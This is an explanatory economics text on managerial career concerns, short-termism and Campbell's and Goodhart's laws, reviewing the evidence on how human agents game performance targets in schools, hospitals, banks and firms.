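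The manager will invest only if s is above 0.75. Employers who work this out will assume that any project the manager does propose was very promising, so a failure will look even worse. The threshold rises to 0.875, then to 0.94, and the only stable result is that nobody invests. Holmström did not think real firms reached this extreme. Managers who know they are talented may take risks to prove it, for instance, and the rewards of a great reputation may be large enough to justify the gamble.

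Managers may also protect their reputations by copying each other's investments and ignoring what they privately know, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990. In their model, able managers tend to see the same evidence, while less able managers see noise. A manager who disagrees with an earlier one therefore raises the suspicion that at least one of them is not able. A manager who agrees and turns out to be wrong can share the blame, because able managers may all have seen the same misleading evidence.

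Several studies have found that when large funds herd into a share, its returns tend to be higher in the short term and lower in the long term. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010) shows that this pattern would follow if managers imitated past trades to protect their reputations, since the imitation itself affects prices. A manager judged on this year's return may therefore look wise for buying what other funds are buying, even though investors will lose money on it later.

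### Evidence from fund managers and chief executives

Fund managers are a good group for testing these ideas because their returns are public and researchers can work out how they invested. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 managers with sole charge of American share funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted managers as "terminated" if they lost their fund and then either disappeared from fund management or took over a smaller fund. This happened in about 15 percent of the yearly observations.

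Poor returns increased the risk of termination more for younger fund managers than for older ones, as the theory predicts if employers know less about the young. For a young manager, the risk fell steeply as returns improved from bad to average, but hardly at all from average to excellent. A bold bet could therefore end a young manager's career if it failed but add little job security if it succeeded. Among young managers with the same performance, those whose funds had a very different industry mix from similar funds were also more likely to lose their jobs.

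Younger managers accordingly took less of the risk that comes from a fund's choice of shares rather than from movements in the whole market, and they held more conventional portfolios.

The strongest part of this evidence is the match between the threat and the behaviour, but age is an imperfect measure of career concerns. Older managers in the sample had survived earlier rounds of dismissal and may have been bolder from the start. Age also reflects experience, and Greenwood and Nagel (2008) use it to measure experience in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, their study of fund managers during the technology boom. Chevalier and Ellison mention that older managers may be better entrenched, and they had no data on bonus contracts. A conventional portfolio also does not necessarily harm investors, and many might prefer one.

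Employers also judge managers on things other than results. Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2014) find in *Performance Isn't Everything* that past returns and inflows of money largely determine fund managers' careers, but that women are less likely to be promoted than men with similar records. Holmström's model does not include this difference in how employers treat men and women. A manager whose good results count for less has less reason to work for them.

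Evidence on pay is more divided. If career concerns fade with age, firms should replace them with stronger bonuses as managers approach retirement. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found this pattern among American chief executives in 1992. In 1990, Lawrence Kahn and Peter Sherer had found the reverse at one industrial company, where bonuses depended more on performance for managers with less seniority. Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula allows for either. A firm may need its strongest bonuses early in managers' careers if young managers neglect the paid task because unpaid work does more for their reputations. This makes the theory harder to refute with bonus data alone, because a researcher would also have to know which tasks the managers' reputations depended on.

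## Why do agents borrow from later results to improve present ones?

A manager who wants to look able this year can work harder, as Holmström's young managers do, or can improve this year's results at the expense of next year's. A company can put off repairs, cancel training or offer customers a discount to buy in December what they would have bought in January. These actions raise current earnings and lower later earnings by more. Economists call this short-termism or myopia. It is puzzling at listed companies, because investors know that managers do it and lose money if they are fooled. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers would neglect the long term only if they owned too little stock, were paid for accounting profits, or misunderstood what moves share prices.

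### Models in which nobody is fooled

Narayanan (1985) traced short-termism to managers' concern for their reputations. A manager chooses between a project that pays early and one that pays more but later, and outsiders cannot see what the manager knew when choosing. Early profits raise the manager's reputation and wage sooner, so the manager may take the quick project at the shareholders' expense. The temptation is weaker when the manager is more experienced, the contract is longer or the firm is riskier, because an early profit then does less to raise the next wage.

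Stein (1989) answered Jensen in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* by showing that managers who care about today's share price will sacrifice later value even if investors understand what they are doing. The more managers care about the price, the more value they sacrifice.

A small example shows why. Suppose the share price rises by 3 for each unit by which earnings beat investors' expectations, because investors think part of any surprise will last. The manager can borrow b from the future, which adds b to earnings now and costs b + b² later, so the company's eventual value falls by b². The manager puts weight p on today's price and 1 − p on eventual value, and so maximises

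3p(b − b̂) − (1 − p)b²

where b̂ is the borrowing that investors expect. The manager cannot change b̂, and borrows until 3p = 2(1 − p)b, which gives

b = 3p / (2(1 − p))

At p = 0.4, b is 1. Investors can do the same calculation, so they expect borrowing of 1 and the earnings don't surprise them. The price does not rise, and the company loses one unit of value.

The manager still can't do better by stopping. These are the manager's payoffs at p = 0.4:

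| | Investors expect no borrowing | Investors expect borrowing of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager borrows nothing | 0 | −1.2 |
| Manager borrows 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Investors who expect borrowing also mark down the shares for the value they expect to lose, but the table omits this discount because it is the same whatever the manager does. Borrowing leaves the manager better off by 0.6 in both columns, and Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. This is another case of signal jamming, but this time the hidden action destroys value.

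The loss grows quickly as the manager cares more about the price, from 0.14 at p = 0.2 to 5.06 at p = 0.6.

In Stein's full model, earnings are partly luck and partly lasting, and the lasting part drifts from year to year as ability does in Holmström's. Investors treat a fraction α₀ of any surprise as lasting. At an interest rate r, a surprise of one unit therefore adds α₀/r to the share price. The manager sells a fraction π of their shares each year, keeps the rest, and borrows until

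c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/r)

where c′(b) is the amount the firm gives up next year for the last unit it borrows. The efficient figure is 1 + r. If r is 10 percent, π is 0.2 and α₀ is 0.5, then c′(b) is 2.75, so the manager turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 175 percent. No survey has found firms demanding anything like that. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers reported in 1995 that large American companies required an average of about 12 percent after inflation, which is above the cost of capital but not wildly so. The formula covers only spending that investors cannot see, and its direction is more believable than its size.

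The fraction π can represent anything that makes today's share price matter to the manager, such as a possible takeover, a need to issue new shares, or pay tied to the share price. Stein's model also predicts that the pressure to inflate current earnings will be weaker at companies with no product, because their current earnings reveal little about their future. In the model, α₀ is low for these companies, so their managers have little to gain by inflating earnings. Stein reports a joke among analysts of such firms: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." This fits Jensen's earlier examples of young companies like Genentech, which invested heavily, lost money and still had high share prices.

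### Hidden investment and visible investment

A company's accounts record a new factory as an investment. Extra staff time spent on keeping clients happy looks like a rise in costs, and a low price meant to win customers for the long term looks like a thin profit margin. Managers who want to inflate earnings will therefore cut client service and raise prices before they cut spending on factories. Stein concludes that the figures easiest to study, such as spending on plant and equipment, are the least likely to show myopia.

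Stein's example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that funded small technology firms through a subsidiary. Until 1985, those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's earnings. Then a change in accounting standards added them, and the losses averaged 18 percent of profits over the next three years. Analog's new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research continued to grow. Stein offers this single case only as suggestive.

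Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole showed in 1993 that managers who care about the current share price invest too little when investors can't see how much is invested, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. In the second case, managers invest heavily to advertise good prospects.

Suppose a company that invests k gains a net value of θk − ½k², where θ is 1 for an ordinary company and 2 for a promising one. The best investment is 1 for the ordinary company, for a value of 0.5, and 2 for the promising one, for a value of 2. Managers again put a weight of 0.4 on today's price. If investors took an investment of 2 as proof of promise, the ordinary company's manager could copy it. The price would be 2 and the true value 0, for a payoff of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from investing 1. To be believed, the promising company has to invest about 2.38, the point at which copying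 no longer benefits the ordinary company's manager. That is almost a fifth too much, and it lowers the promising company's value from 2 to 1.93.

The form of managers' pay can also distort their long-term investment. Narayanan (1996), in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, found that managers paid only in cash invest too little, while those paid only in stock invest too much.

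Share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, and Jensen inferred from this that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that a myopic manager approves only projects with exceptional returns, so an announcement is good news partly because the manager has been turning down merely good projects. Under Bebchuk and Stole's account, investors who bid up the price could be rewarding a company for investing too much.

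### Evidence that managers do it

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, surveyed about 400 executives and found that 78 percent would give up at least a little long-term value for smoother earnings. To meet an earnings target, 80 percent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even at a small cost in value, but only 8 percent would change an accounting assumption. The survey took place soon after the Enron scandal, when auditors were watching the books closely. It records what executives thought they would do, and mostly concerns small sacrifices.

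*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that growth in research and capital spending was lower in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested. Chief executives often receive shares that they cannot sell for several years, and many sell soon after the shares vest, so the current share price matters more to them around that date. The board set the date years earlier, before anyone knew what opportunities the company would have that quarter. In an earlier version of the paper, the difference in research growth between chief executives at the 75th and 25th percentiles of vesting shares was 0.11 percent of the company's assets, over a third of the average growth rate. This is good evidence that concern for the current share price affects investment, but it doesn't show that the missing projects were worth doing, and some may only have been delayed.

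Flammer and Bansal (2017) come closer to showing that long-term executive pay affects company value. They compared companies whose shareholders narrowly passed proposals for such pay with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. The results of such close votes are nearly random. Companies that passed the proposals later had higher value and better operating performance, and invested more in innovation. The estimate applies to companies whose shareholders were evenly split, which may not be typical.

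Comparisons of listed and private companies are less conclusive. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), compared listed and private companies of similar size in the same industry, assuming that private owners feel less pressure from share prices. Listed companies invested 3.7 percent of their assets a year and private ones 6.8 percent. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, as Stein's α₀ would predict. But Naomi Feldman and colleagues, using American tax returns, found in 2021 that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, above all in research, and that companies shifted their investment towards research after listing. A company chooses whether to list, often because it has something to invest in, so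 neither comparison isolates the effect of short-term pressure.

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) estimates that pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and reduces welfare by about 1 percent. Terry based these estimates on a growth model fitted to evidence that companies that only just met forecasts had slower growth in research spending, and that managers who only just missed them earned less.

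### Why the damage doesn't show in profits

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan asked why, if short-termism is a serious problem, its consequences have not appeared. Critics have complained about it since the late 1970s, long enough for the harm they feared to show up, yet American corporate profits are high as a share of the economy, and share prices are high relative to earnings. Kaplan adds that if listed companies were leaving good long-term projects unfunded, venture capital funds could make extraordinary returns by funding them, but they have not done so for most of the period since the late 1990s.

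Japan's decades of slow growth since the 1980s do not suggest that ignoring the share price is enough for strong long-term growth. Critics in the 1980s held up Japan as the alternative. Stein cites a survey of about 500 American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last.

Kaplan's argument works well against claims of large damage but less well against Terry's estimate. Slowing growth by 0.05 percentage points a year leaves output about 2 percent lower after 40 years. Tax cuts, cheaper imports and weaker competition could easily hide a loss of that size in the profit figures. Venture capital funds also can't make up for an established company's neglect of customer service.

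Some pressure for quick results may even do more good than harm. In *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, Thakor (2020) models managers who prefer long projects because they can extract more from the firm that way. Insisting on short projects then raises the value of some firms. In Terry's model, too, the pressure disciplines managers whose interests differ from the shareholders'. Shareholders can therefore be right to judge managers on this year's profits, even when the economy as a whole loses some research.

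### Would half-yearly reports help?

American companies have had to report every quarter since 1970, after 15 years of half-yearly reports. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside their annual report. The Cato Institute notes that President Trump supports the change as a cure for short-termism, while the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, mainly wants to let companies and their investors decide. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, supports the proposal because it believes the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions.

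The SEC's proposal drew more than 200,000 comment letters, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99 percent opposed. The commissioners must vote again before the rule can take effect. On 24 November 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described it as a proposal and reported a group of Wharton professors' view that it overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

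The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the text of the proposal, reviews what happened when companies' reporting frequency changed:

| Setting | Change | Effect on investment or short-termism |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–70 | From annual to half-yearly to quarterly | Large fall in investment; less innovation |
| European Union | From half-yearly to quarterly | More overproduction and cuts to discretionary spending |
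| United Kingdom, 2007 and 2014 | Quarterly reports required, then optional | Little or none |
| Singapore | Quarterly reports required above a threshold | No sign of myopia, but smaller firms lost value |

The SEC calls this evidence mixed. The American studies describe markets with far fewer institutional investors and much slower information. The British result is also a weak test, because the quarterly statements there needed only a general description of the company's position. Many contained no sales or earnings figures, which left managers little to inflate.

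Supporters of quarterly reports read some of the same studies differently. One research group, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), attributes the fall in American investment to closer monitoring, which it says stopped managers from pursuing growth for their own benefit. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, who measured the fall, thought myopia was the best explanation. The Committee also says Stein showed that reporting frequency is not the cause, but his model doesn't vary the frequency.

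The Committee's most striking evidence is that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure while reporting every quarter. This refutes the idea that quarterly reports prevent all long-term investment. But data centres are among the most visible investments, so Stein would not expect managers to cut them, and Bebchuk and Stole's model allows for companies building too many. The spending is little evidence of whether managers cut training, maintenance or customer service.

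There is stronger evidence that less frequent reporting has costs. The Committee cites Robert Stoumbos's estimate that moving from half-yearly to quarterly reports narrows the gap between buying and selling prices by 1.6 percent. Salman Arif and Emmanuel De George found that the shares of half-yearly reporters react almost twice as strongly to other companies' earnings news, and that the reaction later partly reverses, which suggests investors were guessing.

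Half-yearly reports would remove some opportunities for gaming. Moving a sale from April into March would no longer change any published figure, although moving one from July into June still would, and each remaining report would probably carry more weight. Many companies might also keep publishing quarterly earnings. Larger companies already issue a voluntary earnings release with 92 percent of their reports, compared with 56 percent for smaller ones. If the large companies keep doing so, investors will still react to every quarterly surprise, and managers will have the same reason to borrow from later results. The SEC expects reporting frequency to have less effect on investments that pay off in five or ten years, and concedes that executive pay and companies' earnings forecasts may matter more.

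## What does Campbell's law claim, and does the evidence support it?

In the economic models of gaming, a bonus for features harms maintenance only if the two compete for the contractor's effort, and a manager borrows from next year's earnings only if this year's share price matters to them. Campbell's law has no such conditions, and people often cite it as proof that every target fails. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, presented an early version of the paper containing the law at a conference in Hungary in 1974. He made two claims, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

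### Two claims in one sentence

Campbell (1976) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". He called these "pessimistic laws" and thought they held at least in the United States.

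Campbell's law claims both that the indicator no longer means what it used to and that the work it tracks changes for the worse. Either claim can be true without the other. If an ambulance crew takes eight and a half minutes and the office records less than eight, the record is wrong but the service to the patient is unchanged. A factory that makes only heavy nails because the ministry counts tonnes may report its tonnage accurately, but builders still can't get small nails.

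Campbell gave the example of Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote counts, even though officials took elaborate precautions over elections and few over the census. He attributed this to how each was used. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had a constant reason to tamper with them, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

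### Campbell's examples

Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Campbell, drawing on a 1966 study by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, describes how officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime. Nobody else kept a record of complaints, so this was hard to check. Plea bargaining also raised the rate, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

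In Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions that would appear in the final test, and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests may well be a good guide to what children know when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value when the score becomes the aim.

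Soviet planners judged factories by the quantity they produced. A factory judged on the monetary value of its output made a single product, to avoid stopping to retool. One judged on weight made its heaviest item, such as the largest nails, and one judged on item count made the smallest. Campbell notes that all three measures had been useful summaries of productivity before they became official goals.

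Campbell's grimmest example is from the Vietnam War. Military estimates of enemy casualties were too high to be believed, so the US armed forces began to count only the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to judge units. Campbell argues that having bodies to count became a military goal in itself, and he partly blames that goal for the massacre of civilians at My Lai.

Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". He chose the examples because they were failures, so they show that targets can go badly wrong but not how often they do. His paper also mentions an indicator that doesn't fit the law, the cost-of-living index. He lists it among the figures that governments already used in decisions, but describes it as relatively immune to distortion. This is probably because shopkeepers gain nothing by misreporting their prices, and the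 statisticians who compile the index aren't judged on whether prices rise.

Campbell proposed studying such indicators to learn what protects them from corruption. He also wanted institutions with a reason to expose it, because an outside evaluator had caught the contractors in Texarkana and the teachers' union had acted as a watchdog over a similar scheme in Seattle. He thought several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956. Finally, he asked researchers to evaluate programmes but refuse to evaluate the individuals who ran them, since administrators whose careers are at stake will sabotage the evaluation, though this advice is of little use to a principal who has to judge an agent.

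### Goodhart's law and the economic models

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy, and Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated it in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. Economists had found a steady relation in British data between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money that people and firms held, and the Bank hoped to use it to control the money supply. In 1971 the Bank lifted its ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Broad money, which includes most bank deposits, then grew by about a quarter a year for two years, far faster than that relation predicted. Banks had begun to compete for deposits, so when interest rates rose, deposits also paid more, and people had little reason to hold less in them.

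Nobody in this episode falsified a record or tried to look good. Goodhart's law is about a statistical relation, which can break down for any of the reasons that its later variants describe, whereas Campbell's law is about people under pressure and adds that the pressure damages their work. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her wording is closer to Campbell's claim about the indicator.

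Unlike both laws, the economic models include conditions under which relying on a metric should do no damage. In a 2011 volume edited by Heckman and colleagues, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke sort gaming by how much effort on a task raises the metric (m), how much it raises the final outcome (v) and how costly the effort is (c). If m equals v for every task, the agent does exactly what the principal wants, however much the principal relies on the metric.

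When m and v differ, what happens depends on v and c:

- If v and c are both zero, the agent is only relabelling. The metric rises and nothing else changes. A principal who knows by how much can subtract it and lose nothing.
- If v is zero or negative and the action uses up time or money, the agent is wasting resources, so both of Campbell's claims hold.
- If v is positive but differs from m, the agent does useful work in the wrong proportions.

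Campbell's word "corrupt" fits the last case badly, because the principal gets less than the ideal but may still get much more than an agent with no target would have produced. To find out whether a target did harm, researchers have to compare the results with what would have happened without the target.

### When agents keep their own records

Teachers who fill in answers for their pupils leave two traces. The class's scores jump one year and gain little or even fall the next, and many pupils give the same unlikely answers to a run of questions. Honest classes seldom show both. Jacob and Levitt looked for the combination in more than 35,000 Chicago classrooms to estimate how common cheating was. In 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the usual exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. This table gives the average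 gain since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale:

| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

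The second row may be the most worrying, because these children had learned only about half of what a typical Chicago class learns in a year, yet their scores on the first test looked normal. The third row is more reassuring, because it means that large gains were often real.

The study also tests whether heavier use of an indicator corrupts it more. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed to meet minimum scores. The rate of detected cheating on a given test averaged 1.1 percent, and each rule added roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points to that rate in classes one standard deviation below average. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Campbell's claim about the indicator therefore held only where the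 new rules posed a threat.

Cheating also depended on opportunity. Classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to deal with two different tests, were 65 percent less likely to show signs of cheating. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50 percent more likely to cheat, which supports Campbell's call for outside evaluators. Only third-grade teachers could do this, however, so part of the difference may come from the grade. The true rates of cheating are probably higher than the estimates, because the method misses most moderate cheating. In a computer simulation, Jacob and Levitt altered three answers for a quarter of a class, and the method detected the change only 4 percent of the time.

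According to Courty and Marschke's review, Brian Jacob found in 2005 that maths and reading scores in Chicago rose sharply after the new rules, but that teachers also moved away from science and social studies and placed more pupils in special education.

In the job-training programme, centres that chose when to close trainees' files raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent. Courty and Marschke found that this practice also did real harm, which the government could not correct by subtracting 11.3 points from the rate. According to their later review, centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who were in training that month gained less in earnings.

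In the same programme, removing a metric because it looked corrupting may have made results worse. Centres had also been judged on how much they spent for each trainee who found a job. Officials believed this cost measure encouraged quick placements over proper training, and they phased it out in the early 1990s. Marschke reported in 2002 that centres then offered more classroom vocational training, and that trainees' earnings gains fell. Classroom training was the longest and most expensive of the main services and had the smallest effect on earnings, so the cost measure had apparently discouraged a poor use of money. The study could not rule out that the measure had also led centres to cut corners.

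Much of this literature is about altered answer sheets and conveniently chosen dates, partly because researchers can recognise them. Courty and Marschke note that pure relabelling probably does less direct damage than misallocated effort, which is much harder to prove. To show that a centre trained the wrong people, a researcher has to know how much the people it didn't train would have gained. The published evidence may therefore overstate how much of gaming is falsification and understate the harm from honest work on the wrong things.

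### Waiting-time targets in England

From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave each English health service trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services, a public rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could be dismissed. In the reported figures that Bevan and Hood (2006) describe, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by spring 2004. In the same figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission in March 2003, compared with 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

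Ambulances provide the closest comparison. All four countries had adopted the same target of reaching 75 percent of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met the target, and only England tied it to a rating that could damage a service's reputation. The other three missed it by a wide margin, so the target alone did not achieve much.

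Some of the English improvement was false. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, which left a spike in the figures just below the limit. Trusts also differed in what they counted as life-threatening, from under 10 percent of emergency calls to over 50 percent. Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said that they had.

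But the figure from the patient survey had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, so at least part of the gain was probably real.

The most serious evidence for the process claim comes from an eye clinic at a large hospital. The clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, the hospital moved effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one, although the unmeasured task was more valuable. It could do this without falsifying any records.

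Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody can say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suggest that ministers may not have wanted to look for gaming, and note that supervisors in the Soviet system went along with it because their own success depended on the same numbers. The outside evaluator Campbell proposed may therefore need to be independent of the principal as well as the agent.

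### Did the four-hour target save lives?

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studies how the emergency target affected patients' health. The target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent (later 95 percent) of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, while it earned about $140 for treating an average patient.

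The target applied to every hospital in England, so there were no hospitals without it to use as a comparison. Gruber and colleagues instead used the distribution of waiting times, which showed a very large number of patients leaving just before the four-hour mark. They estimated what the distribution would have looked like without the deadline, then compared actual treatment and deaths with what that smoother distribution implied. This method assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through resembled those they did not. The researchers found little meaningful difference in the patients' recorded characteristics, but doctors may have noticed things that the records don't contain.

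An earlier version of *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* found that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, and the extra admissions used so few hospital resources that they seem to have been a way to meet the target. Payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent. But among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent, and deaths within a year fell by 3 percent. The published version (2023) keeps the main estimates.

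Shorter waits are a more likely explanation for the fall in deaths than the rise in admissions. Mortality fell most in the patient groups whose waits fell most, but it did not fall more in groups whose admissions rose more. The researchers caution in their VoxEU summary that this comparison between groups is not itself causal.

These results are compatible with the stories about gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, and a study based on records of time inside the department can easily miss that wait and any harm it did. The method also measures the effect of the deadline on hospitals that had already reorganised around it, with computer systems that flagged anyone who had waited three hours, so it leaves out the drawbacks and benefits of the reorganisation itself.

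In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman compared English hospital trusts during the years when waits fell fastest, looking for signs that hospitals had neglected other work or gamed the waiting-time measure. They found large improvements in waiting times and none of the side effects they tested for. Gruber and colleagues, who had records for individual patients, did find distorted admissions. A trust's overall figures can easily hide changes that mainly affect patients close to the deadline.

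American evidence on heart surgery is more mixed. In 1989, New York began to publish death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Bevan and Hamblin cite an account that by 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted death rate in the country, largely because hospitals named as poor performers had taken action. But David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that such report cards reduced welfare overall, because hospitals and surgeons chose healthier patients. Such selection would also lower the published rate wherever the adjustment for illness was incomplete.

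### Experiments with loans, lessons and clocks

Several studies compare agents who received a reward with agents who did not, which makes it easier to isolate the reward's effect. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) analyses a trial at a large American bank, which moved one group of small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based partly on the volume of loans they made and left the others on salary. Loan volume is an interim metric because the bank learns only later who will repay. In an earlier version of the study, the new pay raised approval rates by 31 percent and loan size by 15 percent, and made loans 28 percent more likely to default. The new pay gave officers who were responsible for judging borrowers a reason to approve doubtful ones.

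Two experiments with teachers had very different results. *Teacher Incentives* (Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in Kenya, half of them randomly assigned to a prize scheme. Teachers at the best-scoring and most-improved schools could win prizes worth 20% to 40% of a month's salary. Pupils who missed the exam counted as low scorers, so that teachers could not gain by keeping weak pupils away. In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the rewarded exams, enough to move a median pupil to about the 56th percentile, but they did no better on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The gains disappeared after the scheme ended.

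In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman studied 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 200 of them, teachers could earn a bonus that rose with the average improvement in test scores, either of their own pupils or of the whole school. The bonuses came to only about 3 percent of annual pay. After two years, pupils in those schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other 100. They also did better in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonus, and on questions designed to test understanding as well as those that could be answered by rote. Teachers were absent just as often, but they taught more and gave more homework when they were present.

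Differences between the tests may explain part of this. A testing firm, Educational Initiatives, wrote the Indian tests to the researchers' specifications and included unfamiliar questions, so practising old papers would not have helped much. Better reading may also have helped pupils in every subject, so that teaching the rewarded subjects improved results in the unrewarded ones. But the schools, countries and bonus formulas also differed, and two experiments can't separate the effects of all these differences.

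Hong and colleagues measured the trade-off between quantity and quality in the Fujian factories more closely than was possible in either of these experiments. They found a clear loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. Workers already paid by the piece had presumably traded away some quality before the Fujian experiment began. Studies that compare a new target with the previous system may therefore find only a small effect because the old system had already caused the harm.

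### When does a target do harm?

The claim about the indicator has held up well. When researchers could compare a rewarded number with an independent check, they usually found that some agents had inflated it, though most had not inflated it enough to make it useless. The claim about the process holds only under certain conditions. The comparison below covers two of them, whether the agent could alter the record or control its timing and whether the metric missed valuable work that the agent could neglect.

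| Setting | Control over the record | Valuable work left out | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-training centres | Yes | Long-term skills | Smaller earnings gains where timing was most common |
| English eye clinic | Not needed | Follow-up appointments | At least 25 patients lost their sight |
| English emergency departments | Partly | Some | Fewer deaths, higher costs |
| American loan officers | No | Judging borrowers | More defaults |
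| Kenyan teachers | No | Lasting knowledge | No lasting gain |
| Indian teachers | No | Little, given the tests | Better results, even in unrewarded subjects |
| Fujian factories | No | Quality | More output, more defects |

When the people being measured control the record, the number is more likely to become unreliable, but their control is a poor predictor of whether the target does harm. Emergency patients did better under a target that hospitals could partly manipulate, and loan officers did damage without falsifying anything.

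The value of the neglected work compared with the measured work is the better predictor. A shorter wait in an emergency department is good for patients in itself, so even a hospital that cared only about the target had to do something useful to meet it. A new appointment at an eye clinic is also useful, but less so than checking on a patient who is going blind. The numerator in Holmstrom and Milgrom's bonus formula includes the same comparison.

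Sharp thresholds make gaming more attractive because a tiny change in the number can bring a large reward, as it did at eight minutes, four hours, 15 percent of pupils and the end of the programme year. The Indian bonus mostly rose in proportion to improvement, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on a few pupils near a pass mark. However, the four-hour emergency target apparently saved lives despite its sharp threshold.

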